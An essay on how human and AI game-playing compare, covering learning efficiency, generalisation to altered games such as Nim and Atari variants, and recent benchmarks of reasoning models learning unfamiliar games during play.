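If built-in knowledge counts for agents, it should also count for people, and some researchers argue that this removes the apparent human advantage. People learn new games quickly because they already know about objects, goals and other minds. They acquired that knowledge during childhood or inherited it through hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. Both processes are a kind of learning from experience, so a fair count should include them, and people would then need at least as much experience as a self-play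 agent.

A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 waking hours. AlphaStar's 200 years of play are about 1.75 million hours, or 15 times as many, and OpenAI Five's 45,000 years are about 3,400 times as many. Childhood could therefore account for much of the gap in experience between humans and AlphaStar, but for little of the gap with OpenAI Five, even if every waking hour taught the child something useful for Dota 2.

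Evolution's contribution is harder to count. One objection to counting it as experience is that the genome has too little room to pass on much of what ancestors experienced. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, while a human brain has about 100 trillion connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit a genomic bottleneck in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). Genes can't specify each connection, so they have to encode general rules for wiring a brain.

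This shows that people don't inherit anything like a finished network for adult skills, but they may still inherit a lot. OpenAI Five's network has about 159 million weights. At four bytes each, they take up 636 megabytes, which would fit in the genome if it encoded nothing else. But the genome also encodes the rest of the body, and only part of it affects the brain. Zador concludes that innate structure matters a great deal, since many animals can do most of what they need soon after birth. A compact set of wiring rules could give a child a large head start in learning about objects or faces.

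A better objection is that humans did not evolve to play Go, chess or StarCraft. Whatever people inherit must be general enough to help with games that didn't exist when it evolved. A self-play agent, by contrast, gets all its experience from the game it will play, so the 44 million chess games that trained AlphaZero did not help it play shogi.

The reply is that people designed those games for other people, and filled many of them with things human players would recognise. Dubey and colleagues' results support this for video games, where hiding the familiar cues made players about ten times slower. The reply applies less well to Go, where the plain stones on a grid don't look like anything dangerous or edible. Go players still become professionals after playing a small fraction of the games AlphaGo Zero played, though they also learn from teachers and centuries of recorded games.

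The evolution argument therefore shows that hours of play can't prove the human brain has a better learning method than an agent does, because the two start with such different preparation. The argument matters less to someone who wants a new task learned soon. A person already has the benefit of ancestry and childhood, which will help with the next task too, whereas an agent like OpenAI Five would have to begin its thousands of years of practice again.

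## Playing well in situations unlike the training games

Thousands of years of practice are worth much less to an agent if they help only in situations like those it practised. *Generalisation* means performing well in situations that differ from those met in training, and researchers often measure failures of it as a gap:

generalisation gap = average score in training situations − average score in changed situations

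An agent that averages 80 points on its training levels and 50 on new ones has a gap of 30. An agent that plays badly everywhere can still have a small gap. If it averages 10 points on its training levels and 9 on new ones, its gap is only 1.

The gap also depends on what has changed. The agent may face a position that never came up in training, even though the rules are the same. The game may look different or have a new layout, as when designers recolour the ball or redraw a maze. Or the rules may change, for example if an opponent's piece stops moving. An agent can cope with one of these changes and fail at another, so any claim that an agent generalises needs to specify the kind of change.

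### New positions in Nim

Nobody knows the best move in most chess positions, so researchers can't check an agent's move in every position. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) therefore used Nim, a children's game with a complete mathematical solution. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The solution uses the *nim-sum*. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. The nim-sum has a 0 in every column with an even count and a 1 in every column with an odd count. If it is zero, the player to move loses against correct play. Take heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3:

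| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every column contains two 1s, so the nim-sum is 0. Any move changes a single heap, which leaves at least one column with an odd number of 1s. The opponent can always make every column even again. The empty board has a nim-sum of 0, so by doing so each turn the opponent takes the last counter.

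With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the player to move wins. In binary the heaps are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. From left to right, the columns contain one, two, two and five 1s, which gives a nim-sum of 1001, or nine. Removing the whole heap of nine leaves 1, 3, 5 and 7, whose nim-sum is 0.

Because the best move is known in every position, Zhou and Riis could distinguish two levels of mastery. A *champion* gets the best possible result against any opponent from the game's standard starting position. An *expert* finds the best move in every legal position. Suppose a board has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. A player can become a champion by memorising that the first move is to take both counters from the larger heap. An expert must also know how to play the heap of two after some of the single counters have gone, taking both counters if an even number of singles remains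 and one if the number is odd.

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on boards with five, six and seven heaps, containing 1, 3, 5 counters and so on. These boards have 3,840, 46,080 and 645,120 possible positions, far fewer than chess has. Each agent used a small LSTM network that started from random weights, and ran 50, 60 or 100 search simulations per move, depending on the board.

After about 500 rounds of training, the value network could tell winning positions from losing ones 90% of the time with five heaps and just over 60% with six. With seven it did no better than chance, and its preferred moves were hardly better than random ones. Yet the seven-heap agent's rating against its own earlier versions had risen for about 420 rounds before levelling off. A rising self-play rating is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned the principle behind a game.

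The five-heap agent chooses its opening move well, as its network gives a probability of 97.9% to taking the whole heap of nine. But if the first player mistakenly takes two counters from the heap of seven, the heaps become 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, and the only winning reply is to take seven from the heap of nine. The network gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. After more than four million simulations, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times, because AlphaZero's selection rule lets it ignore moves that look unpromising.

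More search did help in a six-heap position where the network was less confident in its mistake. The winning move received 0.3% of the visits after 1,024 simulations, 54% after 65,536 and 99% after about four million. In the opening position with seven heaps, search had almost no guidance because the network gave all the moves similar probabilities and rated every resulting position as roughly even. Taking 7 from the heap of 11 and taking 11 from the heap of 13 both win, but after four million simulations these moves had received only 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits.

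### Why odd and even are hard to learn

Zhou and Riis blame *parity*, whether a number is odd or even. Each column of the nim-sum is a parity calculation, and one counter can reverse the result. If a board has only single counters and a card covers one place that may or may not hold another, you can't tell from the visible counters who is winning. In chess, by contrast, if a card covers one corner of the board and White is a queen ahead on the rest, White is probably still winning.

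Neural networks usually learn by picking up partial clues and improving on them. Parity offers no partial clues, so a network that has worked out most of the calculation may still guess no better than chance. Self-play makes this worse because a weak agent often loses from winning positions, and the training procedure then wrongly labels those positions as losses. If the network learns little from these labels, it guides the search poorly, and the search returns poor targets for the next round of training.

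Two further experiments support this explanation, though neither settles it. The first replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for every position in the five-heap game. The table reached about 80% accuracy in choosing moves, roughly twice the network's, which suggests that the network was a large part of the problem. But the table did about as well as the network at judging who was winning, so the difficulty seems to have affected choosing moves more than evaluating positions.

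In the second experiment, each player had their own heaps. The best strategy in that game is to take one counter at a time, and the agent learned it within ten rounds. This result rules out some faults in the program, but "always take one" is far simpler than almost any other strategy that doesn't involve parity. A harder game without parity would have been a better comparison.

Zhou and Riis found that a standard AlphaZero-style method, with a reasonable amount of tuning, failed on Nim, a game whose solution can be explained in a paragraph. They do not claim that such an agent can never master the game. Their network read the heaps in order, although order makes no difference in Nim, and they did not try designs that ignore it. They also used far fewer simulations than AlphaZero's 800 per move.

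### How far the result applies to chess and Go

Chess positions occasionally work like Nim, especially in endgames where the player who has to move is worse off. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero a position built to imitate a small Nim game. Its network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning one 20.7%. But its value estimate for the winning move was correct, and the search switched to that move after examining three positions.

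Search didn't always correct Leela's mistakes. In a position from a game against the chess engine Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining over a million positions. The older search method in conventional chess engines would normally find such a mate almost at once. This was one selected position, so it doesn't indicate how often Leela makes such mistakes.

Most features of a position in ordinary chess or Go carry some information about who is winning, so the collapse in Nim is not a reason to expect a similar one in those games. Queen Mary University of London, where Riis teaches, describes the results as showing where self-play methods can struggle, without diminishing their success in chess and Go. The distinction between champion and expert still applies to both games. AlphaZero's match results are strong evidence of skill by the champion's measure,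 but much weaker evidence of skill by the expert's.

### The same game with a different look

Early tests of altered games used Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues changed the game in ways such as shifting the paddle or adding a wall in the middle of the screen. Their system learned cause-and-effect rules about objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, and could play the variations without further training. But a separate vision system gave it the list of objects.

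Ordinary agents did far worse. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) describes an agent that scored over 400 points in standard Breakout and at most 3 in the variations. Further training from the old weights didn't help it learn the variations.

Training on a single version of Breakout does little to make an agent learn anything general, so researchers built games that generate new levels automatically. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a collection of such games, and recommended training agents on 500 levels of each and testing them on unseen levels. Agents overfitted heavily in most of the games, meaning they did much better on the training levels than on new ones. In some games the gap was small only because the agents did poorly on both.

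These results are several years old, and methods have improved since. Researchers still use the test, sometimes in a harder form. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, trains agents on only 200 levels of each game, then tests them on new ones.

### Making Atari games easier

An agent may score poorly on a changed game because the new version is harder, even if it learned the original well. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to avoid this problem by making games easier or changing only their appearance. They did this by altering values in the emulated console's memory while the game ran.

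In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down. Delfosse and colleagues had earlier found that agents use the height of that paddle to judge where the ball is. Blüml and colleagues froze the paddle each time the ball travelled back towards the agent. This made the opponent weaker but also removed the agent's clue to the ball's position.

Most agents had trained on 200 million frames of each game, about 926 hours at normal speed. They then played the changed versions with fixed weights. For comparison, 128 people recruited online each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes as a test, and then played one changed version for 15 minutes. The table gives average scores before and after the change for two types of agent, PPO and IMPALA, and for people. The averages leave out the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters of each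 set of games.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Pong | opponent stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway | all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite | ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
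| Kangaroo | no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chased them, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA was the most robust of the standard agents, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. In Freeway, PPO guided its chicken across a busy road 31 times, but only 8 times when the traffic stopped. In Kangaroo, PPO scored no points once nothing could harm the kangaroo.

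The human results need more caution. Everyone played the changed version last, so some of the improvement could come from practice. People could also learn during those 15 minutes, while the agents could not. Each game had only eight or nine participants, and most of them were weak players, which makes their gains look large. Blüml and colleagues calculate the change relative to how far a player was above random play:

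change = ((new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)) / |old score − old random score|

Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong, and the percentage changes are measured relative to that score. People rose from −15.2 to −12.2, a 55% improvement because they had started only 5.4 points above random play. IMPALA fell from 9 to 6, also a three-point change, but a drop of only 10% because it had started 29.6 points above random play. After the change, IMPALA still beat the computer, while the average participant still lost to the computer.

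The paper's title is therefore too sweeping. IMPALA still averaged higher than professional game testers across the changed versions, though the testers' scores came from the original games. A study of skilled players, half of whom played the changed version first, would give a better estimate of the human advantage. But none of these problems explains why agents that had mastered a game dropped to near-random scores when it was made easier, so the evidence that many of them had relied on shortcuts is still strong.

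### Training on more variety

An agent can keep using a shortcut if it works in every training game. A Pong agent loses no points by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, as long as the paddle always follows the ball. If designers froze the paddle in half the training games, the agent would lose points in those games when it relied on the paddle, and training would push it towards watching the ball.

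Training on more levels has a similar effect. An agent can memorise the right moves for a few levels, but with thousands it has to find behaviour that works in many of them. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid puzzles, 1,000 training levels are enough for agents to do about as well on new levels as on the ones they trained on. In Procgen, whose levels vary more, agents need more than 10,000. Training on more levels usually takes more play, so better generalisation comes with lower sample efficiency.

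Varied training helps an agent mainly with the features that designers vary. Training on ten thousand levels of one platform game can prepare an agent for a new arrangement of platforms, but if gravity pulls downwards in every level, the training doesn't prepare it for gravity that pulls sideways. An agent can also play new levels skilfully while pursuing the wrong goal.

Designers can instead change what the agent receives as input. Blüml and colleagues tested agents that saw objects, or simplified images of them, in place of the full screen. In Boxing, the ordinary PPO agent fell from 99 points to −1 when its boxer turned red, while an agent that saw only the objects, with the background masked out, fell from 94 to 80. When the monkeys were removed from Kangaroo, several object-based agents scored zero, like the ordinary one. Agents given information about objects could therefore handle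 many changes in appearance, but often not changes in how the game worked.

### When experience blocks a human expert

Human experts also depend on familiar situations. Chess masters, for instance, lose most of their advantage in recalling positions when the pieces are placed at random. Prior knowledge can even make a person perform worse than someone without it, which psychologists call the *Einstellung* (mental set) effect.

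*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* recounts the original experiment, in which participants had to measure out a given quantity of water using jugs of known sizes. One method solved the first five problems. The next problem looked similar but needed a different method. Many participants said it had no solution, although people who had not seen the first five solved it easily.

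Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found the same effect among strong chess players. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), they gave players positions with a well-known checkmating pattern and a shorter but less familiar win. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the familiar one.

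*Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), by the same researchers, found that when a familiar solution was available, experts were about as good at finding the best one as players three standard deviations below them in skill. The most skilled players were the least affected, so expertise also gives some protection against this effect.

A chess player who overlooks the shorter win resembles the Nim agent that put 97.4% of its probability on one wrong move. In each case, a strong initial preference for one move draws attention away from a better one. The chess player's familiar move still won and the Nim agent's lost, but that is because the researchers designed the chess problem that way. In the water-jug experiment, habit did stop many participants from finding any solution.

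Human skill also transfers poorly to tasks very different from the one practised. In *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016), Giovanni Sala and Gobet pooled 24 studies of chess lessons in schools. Pupils who took the lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on tests of mathematics, reading and general cognitive ability. None of the studies had the ideal design, in which pupils are assigned at random and chess is compared with both another activity and no activity, so the improvement could have come from the novelty of the lessons or the extra attention. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet concluded that the benefits of training in chess, music and working memory were small or absent in the better-designed studies.

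Comparing this result directly with an agent's failure in a recoloured game would be unfair, because mathematics is much further from chess than red Breakout is from ordinary Breakout. AlphaZero is a closer comparison, since its chess training gave it no skill at shogi. A chess master who takes up shogi also has a lot to learn, but can use the ideas of checkmate, material and looking ahead.

### Differences of degree and of kind

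Humans and agents both play worse when a game's appearance changes, and they differ mostly in degree. Dubey and colleagues found that misleading textures slow people down, and agents become more robust when they train on more variety or receive objects as input. Both also rely on familiar patterns, but the Atari agents' performance fell much further, after much smaller changes, than the human studies suggest a person's would.

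A person can use a stated rule, which makes them different in kind from an AlphaZero-style agent. Someone who has learned the nim-sum can play Nim with fifty heaps as well as with five, given paper and enough time. The agent can't learn from a written rule, so its network can only approximate the pattern from the games it has played. In Zhou and Riis's experiments, the approximation got worse with each added heap.

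This advantage comes from being able to use an explanation, and most people would probably not discover the nim-sum by playing. Zhou and Riis describe human mastery of Nim as a single abstract insight, but they tested no human players. The mathematician Charles Bouton published the full theory in 1901, and later players could read it. Some machines can use the rule too, since a few lines of ordinary code can calculate a nim-sum and a reasoning model can be given the rule in writing.

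When the rules change during play, it is harder to tell generalisation from learning. A person who meets stationary cars in Freeway may understand at once that the road is safe, which would be generalisation, or may find out by walking into the first gap and surviving, which would be learning. The Atari study can't separate the two, because its participants had 15 minutes to do both.

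## Learning a new game while playing it

A person who gets better at an altered Atari game over fifteen minutes is learning while playing. The agents in the same study had frozen weights, so their networks did not change during play. Findings like this support the common argument that people adapt to new situations and trained agents don't. The argument is partly right, but "adapting" can mean several things.

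### Search, memory and weight updates

AlphaZero responds to a strange move by searching from the new position, but it doesn't keep the results. If the same position comes up in the next game, it has to work out the reply again.

An agent capable of in-context adaptation can play its fifth game better than its first, because its choices depend partly on a record of what has happened so far, such as the text a language model has already read and written. If someone clears the record, the agent returns to its original level.

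Updating the weights changes the network itself, so the improvement doesn't depend on any record. OpenAI's engineers updated their Dota 2 agent's weights to prepare it for a new version of the game.

An experimenter can distinguish search, in-context adaptation and weight updates by having an agent play a new game ten times, clearing its memory but keeping its weights, and having it play once more. An agent that only searches plays about equally well throughout. One that adapts in context improves over the first ten games and loses that improvement in the eleventh, while one that has updated its weights keeps it. Experimenters can't clear a person's memory this way, and people combine all three. A chess player who falls for a trap can search for a way out, watch for the same trap in the next game and still remember it a year later.

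### The argument that only people adapt

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People get better at an unfamiliar game while they are playing it.
2. A trained agent's weights don't change while it plays.
3. An agent whose weights don't change can't learn from the game it is playing.
4. Therefore people can learn a new game by playing it, and trained agents can't.

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for the first premise. The study recorded 709 games by 32 master's and doctoral students. Each student played one of three games at least 11 times and had no recent experience of it. The games were Four in a Row, Othello on a six-by-six board, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board.

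Each game has an obvious strategy that often fails. In Othello, beginners tend to flip as many discs as they can, which may leave them with few good moves later. The researchers used a computer to value every legal move, then converted the values into shares that add up to 1:

share of move a = exp(V(a) / τ) / Σ exp(V / τ)

V is a move's value, τ controls how concentrated the shares are on the best moves, and the sum covers all legal moves. A player's score for a turn is the share of the chosen move minus the share of the obvious one. If three moves have values of 1, 0 and 0 and τ is 1, their shares are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If the obvious move is one of the two with a value of 0, a player who picks the best move scores about 0.36.

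The median player improved on this measure within the first ten games. On other measures, all 12 Four in a Row players chose the computer's preferred column more often, and all nine CircleCat players got better at cutting off the cat's escape routes. In Othello, 10 of 11 players made better decisions in critical positions, but only seven got better at keeping their own options open while restricting the opponent's. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, at least seven of the 11 would have improved about 27% of the time.

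The second premise is true of AlphaZero in a match, and of language models as companies normally deploy them. This is the designers' choice. They could let training continue, but they would then have a system whose behaviour they had not tested.

The third premise is false because an agent with fixed weights can still learn if it has memory and was trained to use it.

### Training an agent to learn

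In *meta-reinforcement learning*, a policy with memory trains on many different tasks so that it learns how to learn each new one. *RL²* (Yan Duan and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Jane Wang and colleagues, 2016) introduced versions that use a recurrent network, which passes information from one step to the next.

In a simple example of learning during play, an agent chooses between two slot machines. One pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it trains on only one pair, it learns to always choose the same machine, say the left one. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent trains on thousands of pairs, with the better machine on a random side in each pair. It keeps its memory while it plays one pair and loses it before the next.

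Always choosing the left machine now pays out only half the time, so training favours a policy that uses its memory, staying with a machine that paid out and switching away from one that didn't. After one pull, this policy has a 90% chance of choosing the better machine, so its second pull pays out with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If the designers then freeze the weights, the agent can still use its memory to learn which machine is better in each new pair.

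DeepMind applied this idea on a large scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its agent, AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world where each task has its own layout, goal and rules about what happens when objects touch. Some of the rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. DeepMind generated billions of tasks and favoured those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point in training. AdA's memory is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it keeps information from earlier attempts at the same task.

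DeepMind then tested AdA and human players on 30 hand-designed tasks that AdA had not trained on. Both improved with repeated attempts, at about the same rate. AdA did so with frozen weights, which is direct evidence against the third premise.

AdA's results don't show that it could learn any game a person could, because the test tasks used the same world, controls and kinds of rule as the training tasks. AdA learned to investigate what happens when two objects touch because that was useful in training, but doing so wouldn't teach it to play Othello. Its quick learning also came after far more practice than any person could have had. People also bring a lifetime of experience to a new task, but that experience is much less specific to DeepMind's world.

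The argument can still be repaired by changing its third premise to say that agents with fixed weights learn *less* from a new game than people do. That is a claim about particular systems, and most of the recent evidence on it concerns reasoning models.

### Working out hidden rules

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people with reasoning models and deep-learning agents on games whose rules the players had to discover. The 32 human participants lay in a brain scanner and saw coloured squares on a grid, but were not told what the squares did. In Zelda, for example, the player has to find out that one square is a key, another is a door, and some others are deadly.

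Each person played six games with nine levels each, spending 60 seconds on every level. The researchers count twelve games because they count the two participant groups' sets separately. Five games appear in both sets, so only seven are different.

The researchers tested eight reasoning models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. At each step, the models received a text description instead of seeing the screen. It listed every object's colour and position, the score, and what the player was carrying. In the main condition, they also received a general description of games of this kind and hints about how to discover rules. They could reread everything that had happened so far, including their own earlier reasoning.

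One model, DeepSeek V3.2, learned Zelda as it played, without any change to its weights. It first had to work out which square it controlled. It chose "up", saw the dark blue square move up, and concluded that this was its character. After its first win, it inferred that the goal was to carry the orange object to the green one. When it later touched a gold square and died, it considered that gold might be an enemy rather than treasure.

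The main measure was the number of steps a player needed to win a level for the first time. The researchers compared each system's distribution of step counts with the human distribution using *earth mover's distance*, the average distance you would have to shift one distribution to turn it into the other. A distance of 0 means the two are identical. The researchers took logarithms before making the comparison, so the distance reflects ratios between step counts.

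The closest reasoning model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, had a distance of 0.28. The two deep-learning agents, Double DQN and EfficientZero V2, had distances of 3.07 and 3.22. If the logarithms are natural, these distances correspond to typical differences by factors of about 1.3, 22 and 25. EfficientZero V2's figure includes its practice on easier warm-up levels. EMPA, which infers a game's rules from a built-in vocabulary of objects and goals, had a distance of 0.49.

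This measure is based on first wins, so it excludes levels a system never solved. People solved 1,303 of 1,728 levels, or 75%. The best reasoning model by this measure, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 70 of 108, or 65%. EMPA solved 104 of 162, or 64%, and Double DQN solved 225 of 792, or 28%. The totals count each level once for every player or run that had the chance to play it.

People and models played under different rules, so the comparison between them is inexact. People moved on after 60 seconds whether they had won or not, whereas a model had to win twice in a row to reach the next level. A model that got stuck early therefore lost all the later levels too. In another table, Botos and colleagues give DeepSeek V3.2 a success rate of 87% and people 76%, probably because that table leaves out levels the model never reached. The models also had no time limit between steps. The results are good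 evidence that some reasoning models can discover rules in about as few steps as people, but they don't show whether models or people are better at it.

When the researchers switched off DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning and left only observations and actions in the record, the share of levels it solved fell from 65% to 18%. This change removed both the model's chance to think before each move and its notes on earlier thoughts, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

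The models were worse than people at making their solutions more efficient. After first winning a level, people needed a median of 32 steps to win it again, compared with 45 to 88 for the reasoning models. Some of the smaller models replayed their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one.

Botos and colleagues also used the models' activations to predict activity in the participants' brains. In visual areas, the predictions of the best reasoning models correlated with the real activity at about 0.07 to 0.10, while those of the best deep-learning agent stayed below 0.015. Because the researchers reset the model's record at every step in this part of the study, the result concerns how the models represent a game's current state and is not evidence that they learn as people do.

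### When hard work doesn't get you promoted

A model may do well at a new game because it resembles games described in its training text. To prevent this, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed 20 text games with unusual rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard doesn't. Players had five attempts at most games and ten at the five hardest. Half the games kept the same characters and objects each time, while the other half changed them but kept the underlying rules.

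The researchers scored each attempt as a percentage of a reference score, which in most games was the best possible result. They calculated each player's peak score, average over all attempts, and gain from early to late attempts. For the main comparison, they ran eleven models in OpenCode, a *harness*, or software that passes a model its observations, runs its tools and manages its record of earlier events. They also tested some models in their developers' own harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game.

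| Player | Peak | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached higher peaks than any agent, but the peaks were calculated differently for people and agents. The figure of 84.3 for the best students combines the highest student peak from each game, so it includes scores from up to 20 different people, each chosen for that score. An agent's peak is an average over three runs. If its runs peak at 40, 60 and 80, the agent gets 60, whereas the method used for people would give it 80.

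The average student is a better guide to how an ordinary person would do. Ten of the eleven models in OpenCode peaked higher than the average student, and the strongest ones also improved more than twice as much with practice. Even the selected students had a lower average than the best agents. However, the agents could write and run programs, which the students were not allowed to do. In a game of predicting a machine's output, one agent used a program to work out the hidden rule, while two of the most successful students eventually stopped testing the machine.

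The study also includes an experiment similar to the memory-clearing one described earlier. Without any memory of earlier attempts, Claude Opus 5 got slightly worse, with a gain of −5.1. With complete records of its earlier attempts, it gained 11.4. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the improvement must have come from the records.

A complete record sometimes worked better than a summary. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent tried a single combination of a certain type, failed, and wrote itself an instruction never to try that type again, which ruled out a combination that would have worked. A person can make the same mistake, but an agent that keeps only its conclusion has no evidence to correct it with.

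Changing the characters and objects also made learning harder for some models. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when everything stayed the same and by 2.2 when the details changed. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 4.1 and 3.5. Weaker agents sometimes remembered what had worked but not why, and kept ordering the dish at the same place on the menu after the menu had changed.

Li and colleagues suggest that people explore more than agents do. After a disappointing attempt, the top students set a new personal best 13 times out of 39 (33%), compared with 52 out of 238 (22%) for agents. This is weak evidence, because there were only 39 student cases and the researchers chose these students for their high personal bests.

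### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill has also led to a test of learning during play. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the player needed:

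level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

If the human figure is 20 actions, an agent scores 25% if it takes 40 and 1% if it takes 200. Because the ratio is squared, an agent that completes levels by slow trial and error can still score close to zero.

The best models scored under 1% when the test came out. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long records. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that the higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

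ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for puzzle skill. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. With OpenAI's context management, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Astra's two scores come from the same model, so the gap between them shows how much performance depends on what the model can remember. Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they moved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenCode to OpenAI's Codex, which raised its peak from 57.0 to 74.3. The ability to adapt therefore depends on both the model and its harness. The 99.9% score is more relevant to whether a deployed system can learn a new game as efficiently as a person, provided that system has the same context management. The lower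 score is better for comparing models from different companies.

Better learning may not explain all of the rise from under 1%. Developers had known the format for six months by September and could have trained their models on similar games. Astra would still have had to work out each particular game, but it might already have practised probing controls and looking for goals, as AdA had.

### Do unfamiliar games still defeat AI systems?

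Games and AI researcher Julian Togelius and others have argued that current systems handle unfamiliar games badly. In August 2025, he, Yuchen Li and other colleagues introduced *GVGAI-LLM*, a test that shows a language model each scene of an arcade-style game as a grid of characters. The games are written in the same description language as those in "Reason to Play". The models kept making errors in spatial reasoning and basic planning. Better prompts helped somewhat, but the researchers considered the test far from solved.

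In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of games. They used a language model to create simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, an online game shop. Each of 106 people played ten of the games, for two minutes per game. Seven models that could read images played all 100, and the software paused the game every second to give them time to choose their actions. The best model's overall score was 8.5% of the median person's.

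This figure is a geometric mean, which very low scores reduce sharply. An agent that matched people in half the games and scored 1% of the human level in the rest would have a geometric mean of 10% but an ordinary average of just over 50%. Ying and colleagues found that models made almost no progress in 30 to 40% of the games and usually reached 10 to 30% of the human level in the others. They did about equally badly in slower games such as puzzles, so slow reactions can't explain most of the gap.

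Both studies are accurate about the models they tested, but they are no longer good evidence about the best systems. The newest models in AI GameStore were from the same generation as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. By May 2026, Botos and colleagues had found reasoning models that learned simple grid games in about as few steps as people. By October, the best agents did much better than the average student in Learn2Play, and Astra had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3.

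The general claim that unfamiliar games defeat current systems is therefore out of date, though it may still be true of some kinds of game. The later successes all come from games that wait for the player's next move, and in two of the three tests the models received text instead of pictures. These successes don't show how Astra would do in a fast App Store game that never paused.

### Improvement that lasts

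A player can work out a new game quickly and then stop improving. Guo and colleagues looked for this by running four *self-evolving* agents, which store lessons from earlier games and use them in later ones, on the same three games that their human participants played. Over 128 games, the agents sometimes improved for a while but often lost the improvement.

The agents' notes contained sensible advice, such as checking for threats or blocking the cat's shortest route, but the agents didn't reliably follow it. In Four in a Row, an agent might state that it needed to block a line and then misjudge where its piece would land. Better notes do little to prevent such errors. Guo and colleagues conclude that such agents learn the vocabulary of strategy more readily than they learn to apply it.

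The design of these agents may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues also tested two of the four with the model Kimi K3, and EvoTest gained only 1.8 points with practice and ReasoningBank 8.3, while the same model gained 17.1 in OpenCode. Guo and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about these methods of storing lessons than about what language models can learn.

The research organisation Epoch AI tests longer-term improvement with *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The test uses a part of the game that takes an experienced person two to four hours. An agent normally plays this part ten times, can take notes throughout, and is told that only the last two games count. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of those two games.

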